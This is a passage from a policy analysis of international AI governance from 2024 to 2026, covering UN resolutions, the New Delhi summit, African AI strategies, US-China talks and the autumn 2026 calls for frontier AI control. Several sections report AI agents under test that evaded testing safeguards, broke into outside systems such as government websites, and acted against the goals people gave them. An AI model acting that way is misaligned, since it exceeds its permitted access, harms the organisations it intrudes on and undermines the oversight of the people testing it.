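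The American and Chinese drafts at first had fairly distinct groups of sponsors. All the G7 countries and ten African states, including Kenya, South Africa and Morocco, sponsored the American draft. The Chinese draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), had 28 sponsors, including 14 African states and no Western ones. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were on both initial lists. The groups then largely merged, and China became a sponsor of the American text.

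The General Assembly adopts a resolution without a vote when no member asks for one. Neither AI resolution was binding, and both left out military AI. American diplomats had consulted more than 120 countries on the American one, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. A government that opposed either resolution would also have had to explain why it was voting against help for poorer countries. The American representative called AI "an engine for us all to make up lost ground" on the UN's development goals.

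UN members adopted the Chinese-led resolution without a vote, but the United States and China still disagreed about investment restrictions. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had proposed limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role" in the negotiations and then told reporters that such restrictions did not foster an inclusive business environment, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. He was using the resolution's paragraph on trade to criticize a country that had just supported it. The United States could accept that paragraph because it mentions neither export controls nor investment rules, and each side could interpret "non-discriminatory" in its own way.

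### The New Delhi summit

India held the fourth AI summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the first in a developing country. More than 500,000 people visited, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), and over 300 exhibitors took part in its trade fair. The organisers chose seven themes, which they called *chakras*. Each theme has its own section in the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), and each section mentions at least one voluntary tool.

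| Theme | Voluntary tools |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses elsewhere |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
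| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human capital | Guiding principles on reskilling; a playbook on training workers |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles on efficient AI; a playbook on infrastructure |

The signatories mostly "take note" of these tools, which in diplomatic language acknowledges them without endorsing them. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the short declaration. The tools could still help a health ministry in Nepal, for example, save months by copying a system that already works in Rwanda, but the declaration provides no money to adapt or run one.

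Reports give different totals for endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration because they appeared on different days. The Indian government announced 88 on 21 February, of which 86 were countries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The other two were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor regions. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) adds Bangladesh, for a total of 89. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Colombia is the 92nd on the foreign ministry's list.

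Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also signed in New Delhi. Twelve African countries signed, up from seven in Paris, but South Africa did not.

### What the signatories left out

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm". "Safety" was already rare in the Paris statement. The organisers had named one of their working groups "safe and trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, the signatories recognise "the importance of security in AI systems" and mention voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks". Governments in Paris had commended the earlier summits and noted the companies' commitments, but the New Delhi declaration mentions neither of these, nor the new edition of the *International AI Safety Report*.

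The speeches at the summit did not cause this, because the passage on security was already identical to the final one in the revised draft that the Council's secretariat sent EU governments on 10 February (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026).

The United States, Britain, China and the EU all endorsed the declaration. Washington had refused to sign in Paris, but the new text was much easier to accept. It contains nothing on UN governance or information integrity, and the signatories promise to respect national sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who rejected global governance of AI at the summit, could therefore support it without contradicting himself.

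Britain's signature of the New Delhi text is harder to explain. Britain refused to sign in Paris in 2025, saying the text did too little to define global governance and address national security. The New Delhi text has even less on governance, and its two uses of "security" refer to AI systems, not nations. If those objections had been decisive, Britain would presumably have refused again. The American position probably mattered more both times.

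China had also signed in Paris, and the Indian wording suited it equally well. The signatories want "all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI", which is close to the equal right that China claims, and they praise open-source applications. The EU accepted a declaration based on voluntary measures, although its own law already bound the developers of the most capable models. The phrase "appropriate policy frameworks" is broad enough to cover both the AI Act and the absence of any AI law.

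The investment pledges were much larger than anything in the declaration. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, counted more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, and Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) adds $20 billion for advanced technology companies. A Fortune headline put the total at $200 billion. As in Paris, these were pledges to the host country. India is a developing country with a very large market, which gives it bargaining power that Mozambique, another signatory, does not have. The largest offer to other developing countries came from an American company, Microsoft, which said it was on track to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade to bring AI to lower-income countries.

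India's government said it would add more than 20,000 AI chips to the 38,000 available through a national portal. The total would be well below the number the European Commission wants in a single gigafactory.

Many had hoped the summit would help middle powers keep AI's benefits from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Fortune judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Critics objected that company heads had a roundtable alongside the leaders' session, while trade unions and human rights groups had no meeting at that level.

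### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Iraq's delegate, speaking for China and the Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries at the UN, asked for capacity-building and "full inclusion of developing countries". He added that the group's flexibility in the negotiations did not mean it had retreated from these priorities. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence and the participation of groups other than governments.

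The United States chose to let the resolution on the panel pass by consensus when it could have demanded a vote. At the same meeting, it demanded a recorded vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

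The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and come from every region. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The panel's brief goes beyond safety, as the subtitle of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows: "assessment of opportunities, risks and impacts".

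The panel published the 59-page report on 1 July 2026. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026), the panel concluded that AI could bring large advances in science, health, education and farming, but that countries would not share them fairly unless governments invested in infrastructure, skills and governance. The panel also warned that existing safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, as IISD (2026), a sustainable development institute, reports. It was also concerned that governments are making large decisions based on conflicting sources that often do not reflect local conditions.

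Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told UN News (2026) that "AI will not close divides by itself." He said the benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data, while elsewhere the technology can displace workers and leave communities dependent on systems designed without them in mind. On this view, building capacity in poorer countries is a way to prevent harm as well as share growth. Bengio linked the two framings differently, blaming "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" for dictating the speed and direction of AI, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*.

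At the launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said AI could be "the most powerful engine for development" (United Nations, 2026). He argued that the further AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have. The report did not settle whether such rules are desirable, since Washington still opposed heavy regulation. Its co-chairs described it more modestly, as a common baseline of evidence for all governments, according to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

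### The Geneva Dialogue

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN invited all its members, and 163 countries sent delegations, with more than 60 ministers and 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Within the same six weeks, as Tanner and colleagues note, G7 leaders had met the heads of frontier AI companies at Évian in France. Most of the countries that will either buy those companies' models or do without them were represented at the Geneva meeting.

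Before the Dialogue, the organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions from every regional group. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups, including civil society, academics and companies, put safety first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* (2026). Compare the Cloud is a small technology site and gives no figures for each group, so it is unclear how close the rankings were or whether rich and poor governments agreed. If the organisers counted each government equally, developing countries would dominate the total because there are more of them.

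The ranking is consistent with the summary the Dialogue's co-chairs later published, which listed four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is AI's promise for sustainable development, weighed against its risks, and the second is gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The summary is the co-chairs' own account, so it does not commit the governments that attended.

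The co-chairs also wrote that countries need to build "capacity, not access alone". The two big offers to developing countries, American AI packages and downloadable Chinese models, fall short of this standard. They give a ministry access, but the ministry gains capacity when its own staff can adapt the system, test it and decide to replace it. Training under the World AI Cooperation Organization could help if it goes beyond the use of Chinese products. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027 and will start from the panel's next report.

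### What African governments write about AI

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined how African governments present AI. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten countries and the African Union, dated 2023 to 2026, and the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union. Too few such texts exist for reliable statistical methods, so they read each one in full and used their judgement to rate its tone, its emphasis on development and its attention to safety. They also rated how specific the strategies were about institutions.

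All 13 national strategies received the top rating for development, but six received the lowest rating for safety. The table compares the safety ratings for strategies with those for speeches and statements.

| Country or body | Strategy | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
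| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not covered |
| Uganda | Not covered | Low |

Of the nine countries with both ratings, four scored lower in their speeches than in their strategies, and only South Africa scored higher. Foreign audiences mostly hear the speeches, so they may underestimate how much attention officials at home give to risk. The strategies could also overstate that attention, since Iluobe and Selvan warn that they often contain aspirations a government cannot carry out. Their ratings measure how governments present AI, not what governments do about it. Iluobe and Selvan had to exclude some material because of its language, and most African countries have no strategy.

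The two researchers distinguish "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime, from "structural" ones, by which they mean the concentration of power in a few states or companies, weaker democratic control and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. African governments that discuss safety mostly discuss proximate risks. These have identifiable victims, fall under existing regulators and sometimes affect politicians directly. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tension.

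Iluobe and Selvan report that Kenya's strategy addresses the concentration of power, covering both large platforms and "data colonialism", the extraction of data from poorer countries by foreign firms. Nigeria has a formal framework for assessing risks, and Morocco discusses the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country. This evidence is more encouraging than their conclusion that existing strategies seem to give structural risks no attention. The strategies do seem to lack any plan for systems that escape human control.

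Defenders of these priorities usually argue that a government short of teachers and electricity should deal with those shortages first. Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, expressed this view as "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian businessman, thinks Africa should not talk about AI while people lack electricity. Iluobe and Selvan object that AI's harms have already begun, and that technology companies help to decide which subjects seem urgent.

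The first objection holds for disinformation, but governments already attend to that. The objection does not show that a ministry in Benin should use its limited staff time on loss of control, which it could do little about alone. The better argument is that a country's early choices of data centres, suppliers and standards are hard to reverse, whatever it later learns about the risks.

### Is safety a rich country's concern?

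African governments pay most attention to bias, misinformation and similar harms, which Bletchley's organisers left to other forums. Kenya and Nigeria care a good deal about AI safety under the broad definition that Kamala Harris defended in London in 2023. The consultation and the African ratings seem to support the common view that rich countries worry about safety while poor ones worry about being left behind, but this depends largely on how safety is defined.

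Rich governments have the means to work on AI safety, but they have not shown consistent interest in it either. The G7's 2025 statement and the American-led Joint Statement of June 2026 both omit the word "safety".

Testing involves both concerns. Developers and institutes mostly test models in a few major languages and in well-equipped settings. Iluobe and Selvan cite research by Ireri and colleagues, who found that safety evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Hausa, and a medical system tested in a London hospital may fail in a clinic with intermittent power. A government that cannot run its own tests has to rely on tests by the supplier or a foreign institute.

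Some civil society groups in developing countries want to be able to check AI systems before anyone uses them in welfare, health, policing or migration. Their submission to the Geneva Dialogue, Data Privacy Brasil's *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026), asks for funding for multilingual evaluations, independent audits and regional testing centres led from developing countries. Because it comes from civil society, it is not evidence of what governments want.

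Governments have taken some steps in the same direction. Kenya, South Africa, Morocco and Zambia were among the first sponsors of the American-led resolution, which encourages testing before use. At New Delhi, organisations and governments pledged to build datasets and benchmarks for under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The stated aim was to make AI work well for more people, but a benchmark that reveals poor answers in Swahili can also reveal dangerous ones.

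There is less evidence that developing countries prioritize incident response. The sponsors of the American-led resolution supported reporting incidents after AI systems are released, but the Chinese-led resolution, which had more sponsors, does not cover it. Reporting also helps only if someone can act on the report. A country that uses a foreign model has to ask the developer to fix it, and a country with a small market has little leverage.

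The claim about rich countries is therefore right about which subject most governments put first, but it is wrong if it means that developing countries have no use for safety work. They need more of it done locally but lack the money. Kenya is still the only African member of the international network of testing institutes. Britain's institute costs roughly $80 million a year, about 0.03 per cent of the infrastructure pledges Vaishnaw counted in New Delhi.

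## The talks between the United States and China in 2026

By the time 163 delegations met at the UN's Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold their own bilateral talks. The two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their agreements on AI must be pieced together from the two governments' separate accounts, which do not match.

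### Two precedents from 2024

The first official talks on AI between the two governments took place in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the meeting to a dialogue between private experts on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing had run since 2019, and describes the Geneva talks as a discussion of military uses. In the readouts afterwards, American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their industry.

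In November 2024, Biden and Xi met at the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was not legally binding, and outsiders could not verify it. But it set one requirement for one decision, and both governments reported it in nearly the same words.

Geneva had no second round. Eighteen months after Lima, MacCarthy and Schonander noted that the official dialogue had still not resumed.

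### Beijing, May

MacCarthy and Schonander wanted the Beijing summit to restart the talks because of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had impressed British testers that spring. They cite two scholars, S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who pointed out that a cyberattack on China's factories could disrupt the world economy as the COVID pandemic did. They also cite an evaluation in which a Chinese open model, Kimi K2.5, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models. Both arguments belong to the safety-cooperation framing, in which a rival's weak defences endanger everyone else.

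Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The following Tuesday, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would begin a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026).

Relations were hostile in the weeks before the visit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists new American sanctions on Chinese firms and a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Fudan University (2026) nevertheless saw the summit as a move towards a more pragmatic dialogue on AI. Specialists from the United States and elsewhere writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University publication, were more guarded and described the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

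### Washington, September

The AI dialogue began within the trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two countries' economic teams had discussed AI during their consultations. This is apparently the meeting that Taiwan's United Daily News calls the first AI dialogue, led by the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, neither of whom runs a body that tests AI models.

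Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of results. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from the foreign ministry, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, and from a ministry spokesperson's answer in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

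| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
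| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American choice of term |

The two lists agree on substance almost line by line, a closer match than the governments achieved after Geneva, but the governments differ over what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. After the meeting he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* points out that Beijing has not confirmed this. The Chinese spokesperson said only that China attached importance to the American position, that the technology was still advancing and that the parties could seek consensus as it did. Chinese officials continued to write "AI", and the claim that the two sides agreed on the new term rests on the American account alone.

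The dispute over wording is mostly trivial, because the White House uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call AI. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems that far exceed human ability in nearly every field. The Chinese wording is safer for a crisis channel, because an official who read "SI incident" in the researchers' sense could decide that a hacked hospital or a runaway software agent did not qualify.

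Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the leaders had agreed to prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI" together, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The American passages that The Korea Times quotes include commitments to an exchange of views and a channel, but not to joint prevention.

The leaders also described their aims differently. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

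The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls. Earlier rules had limited which advanced chips Chinese companies could buy, but the companies could still rent time on the restricted chips in data centres abroad and use them over the internet. The new rule restricts this remote access to certain advanced chips and servers.

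China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report, notes that Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, sat beside Trump in Shenzhen, and that their departments had helped draft the latest curbs. Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue for the United States, therefore also had a part in the measures that China most wanted to stop.

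After the trip, Trump said he wanted China to have only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, but that China would then make its own. He did not defend the export controls as a matter of principle. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is still the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get with a licence, and Bessent said they had ordered few.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the sidelines of the APEC summit. According to the Chinese account, which came out first, Xi called on both countries to strengthen coordination, guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In the same account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI and drugs, and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", though EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that Chinese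 officials described no specific mechanism.

In his speech to the APEC leaders that day, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In longer extracts published by Interfax-Ukraine, he called super intelligence the largest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution, credited Americans with inventing it and promised prosperity for people everywhere. He described it as "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He framed it almost entirely as an opportunity and treated the danger as a caveat.

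The American side made its claims about Shenzhen the next day, in interviews and at a press conference. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

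| Claim about Shenzhen | Who made it | Support from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control | Xi, in the Chinese account | Partial: Trump spoke of guardrails and careful management |
| Both sides will cooperate more on AI | The Chinese account | Yes, in Trump's later remarks |
| Humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI | Bessent | None in writing |
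| There will be "joint guardrails" | Trump | The Chinese account describes no mechanism |
| Both leaders want "moderate regulations" for safety | Trump, to Fox News, as quoted in Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* | Xi's call for coordination is compatible with it, but he did not mention regulation |

The military agreement would be the most important item if it is real. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contains it. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, because such an agreement would fit Xi's public statements and extend what he agreed with Biden. But in one of Bessent's versions a human takes part in "any" military decision, and in the other only in the launch of a "major" operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024, since an officer who approves a list of targets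 in ten seconds is involved but may not have control.

Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the weaker word. In the VOA report, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says China's military wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, according to Frudd. Liao thinks commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendation unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

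Trump and Xi also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen, the first meeting of all three. Their joint declaration commits them to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* does not list AI among the declaration's subjects. Russia, the most obvious third party to the 2024 promise about human control of nuclear weapons, therefore still seems not to have joined it.

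### Cooperating with a rival

When CNBC asked how Washington could try to beat China while working with it to limit military AI, Bessent said these were two very different matters. He said the United States had to stay ahead in the race, and that requiring a human to take part in launching a major operation had "nothing to do with competition".

He has a point about that kind of rule, because each side applies it to its own forces and neither has to hand over any technology. Cooperation between rivals is easiest when the same event would hurt both and the remedy does not strengthen either. A warning that a laboratory has lost control of a system fits well, because it causes the sender some embarrassment but reveals little about how to build the system. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected an exchange of test methods, which fits less well because the methods can also help hackers. A shared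 limit on how fast companies may develop frontier models would conflict directly with the race, and neither president has proposed one.

MacCarthy and Schonander offer the Cold War as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on satellite monitoring, on-site inspections and exchanges of missile data while each kept thousands of warheads aimed at the other. This did not require trust, because each side could check what the other was doing. MacCarthy and Schonander admit that the comparison is incomplete. Its weak point is verification, since a satellite can photograph a missile silo but not the contents of a model. They propose that the United States and China start with the smaller step of comparing methods for testing whether models help with biological or chemical weapons.

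Bessent's case for separating the two matters had a weakness. In the same interview he said that any attack using AI "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The evaluation of Kimi K2.5 gives some support to worries about Chinese models. But OpenAI, an American company, had by then acknowledged that its own agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. A government that expects dangerous incidents to come only from the other side will design the channel only to receive warnings.

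### What an incident channel must define

AI agents are also the best argument for a channel between the two governments. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the Straits Times article on the talks, asked what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He doubted that either government could assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

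If AI agents being tested at a Californian laboratory entered the control system of a Chinese port on a Saturday night, engineers in China would see an intrusion from American addresses. To prevent a misunderstanding, the laboratory would have to notice what its agents had done and tell its government. An American official would have to decide that the event was serious enough to report, and a Chinese official with the authority to delay a response would have to answer. The message would have to include details the Chinese engineers could check, such as the addresses the agents used and the time the laboratory shut them down. If any of these steps failed, the port's operators would be left to assume the intrusion was a deliberate attack.

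The two governments have publicly settled few of the details. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also reports that the staffing is unclear and that nobody has said what follows an alert. Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models.

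"Its own models" is a sensible starting definition, because a developer's government can often learn more than anyone else about what went wrong, but it fails for models that anyone can download. If a criminal in a third country adapts a Chinese open model to attack an American bank, Beijing may know nothing about it, and Washington cannot tell from the code alone whether the Chinese state was involved. A useful definition would cover such cases by requiring the attacked country to consult the other government before accusing it.

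The governments would also have to decide how the new channel relates to the military ones, which they promised in September to improve, because an AI agent that enters a naval network concerns both. The channel would also be useless if one side did not answer. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that Beijing had declined a call with the defence secretary. Regular test calls, with the same named officials on each side, would at least make a failure to answer unusual.

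### The sceptics and the reply

Zhu Feng, who heads the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, called Shenzhen the friendliest of the three meetings but warned against "excessive illusions". He told Bloomberg that the summit would not change America's basic choice to compete with China. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The trip as a whole mainly produced agreements to keep talking rather than concrete changes, according to an NPR report carried by KJZZ.

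Some sceptics also doubt China's motives. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, thinks Xi is being warm towards Trump to stop further export controls. If she is right, Beijing talks about shared risk partly to keep Trump friendly, and it could lose interest in the subject if the controls remain. The AI dialogue also depends on the officials who negotiate trade, and the trade truce between the two countries runs out on 10 January 2027. Britain's experience suggests that a trade dispute could disrupt the dialogue, since Washington reportedly suspended a technology agreement with London over food standards and a digital tax.

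The talks have already continued through several setbacks. The Geneva channel lapsed after one meeting. In 2026 the presidents met on 19 November despite the American rule of 16 November, and the United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Chan adds that Trump is readier to approve talks because he is confident in America's lead. A president who thought he was losing might see any talks as a concession.

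The sceptics are right that the meetings have so far produced only the promise of a channel, not a working one. Their case is weaker if they mean that such talks are pointless while the rivalry lasts. Chan's own hopes before the Beijing summit were for official channels on AI risk, non-binding safety guidelines and some sharing of information about incidents. The governments have agreed to set up a channel and to discuss the guidelines and information sharing.

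Other governments have a different reason for unease, because the talks exclude them. Within a day, Trump rejected global rules and accepted guardrails for "the two of us". These positions are consistent if he objects to other countries having a say. China's position is harder to reconcile with its diplomacy elsewhere, because Xi tells poorer states that all countries have an equal right to shape AI governance but is now discussing limits on AI with the United States alone.

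### Miami

As of early December 2026, the two presidents expected to meet a fourth time at the summit of the Group of Twenty (G20) large economies near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

New technologies are among the main themes of the G20 summit in Miami, alongside deregulation and energy security, according to the Romanian news site Realitatea (*Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația*, 2026). But Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, that American officials had cut back the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet. Reuters expected them to finalize the tariff cuts and the trade truce there.

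## The calls for control of frontier AI in autumn 2026

Between 21 September and 23 November 2026, governments, companies and the United Nations published three appeals to bring frontier AI under control. Finland and Norway led the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, France led the Paris Call for AI safety and security, and the UN and Barbados led the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. The New Delhi declaration, which governments endorsed in February, did not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm", but two of the three autumn appeals had "safety" in their titles.

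### What brought safety back

The leaders who signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call gave as their reason that AI systems have recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", according to the copy published by the President of Finland. They meant a series of incidents in which AI agents under test had got into the computers of outside organisations. OpenAI had acknowledged break-ins by its own agents, and Britain's AI Security Institute had suffered a similar accident during one of its evaluations.

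Amandeep Gill, the UN envoy, gave the same explanation for the Bridgetown summit. He told Mark Leon Goldberg, host of the podcast Global Dispatches, that its "backstory" was concern about models that had hacked websites, including public ones, and had acted against the goals people gave them.

In 2023 Rishi Sunak had described loss of control as an extreme and unlikely case and advised people not to lose sleep over it. By 2026 his successors could cite real incidents when they discussed the risk with other leaders. These incidents were also easy to discuss because no foreign government had ordered the break-ins, so nobody had to accuse a rival.

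In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX also called for slower development and stricter safety measures, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted continued investment and rapid development. JD Vance's earlier suspicion that established companies ask for rules to hold back their rivals applies here too, since a slowdown benefits whoever is ahead. The incidents are better evidence than the warnings because they embarrassed the companies that reported them.

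By Gill's count, 135 leaders, representing about 70 per cent of the UN's members, mentioned AI at the General Assembly's debate in September, up from close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a reprinted UN report, describes all 135 as raising concerns. Gill told Goldberg more loosely that the countries had mentioned AI "including its risks", so the figure probably measures attention to AI better than alarm about it.

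The order of events supports the view that the incidents changed governments' positions. In June, the American-led Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership left out safety. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica at that month's summit, and all three signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call in September. But Washington also cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June, and its allies learned that American officials had seen a danger the allies could not examine themselves. A government with that experience would want shared testing even if no agent had ever escaped.

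### The Finnish-Norwegian Call

Finland and Norway launched their Call on 21 September, during the week when heads of government gather in New York. It is less than a page long, and the leaders divide their demands among three audiences.

The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Mandatory testing would go further than the commitments companies accepted at Bletchley and Seoul, which were all voluntary. However, the leaders address this demand to companies, which cannot place themselves under a legal duty. The signatories' parliaments could impose one, but no leader promised to ask them to.

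Governments and regional organisations are to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation".

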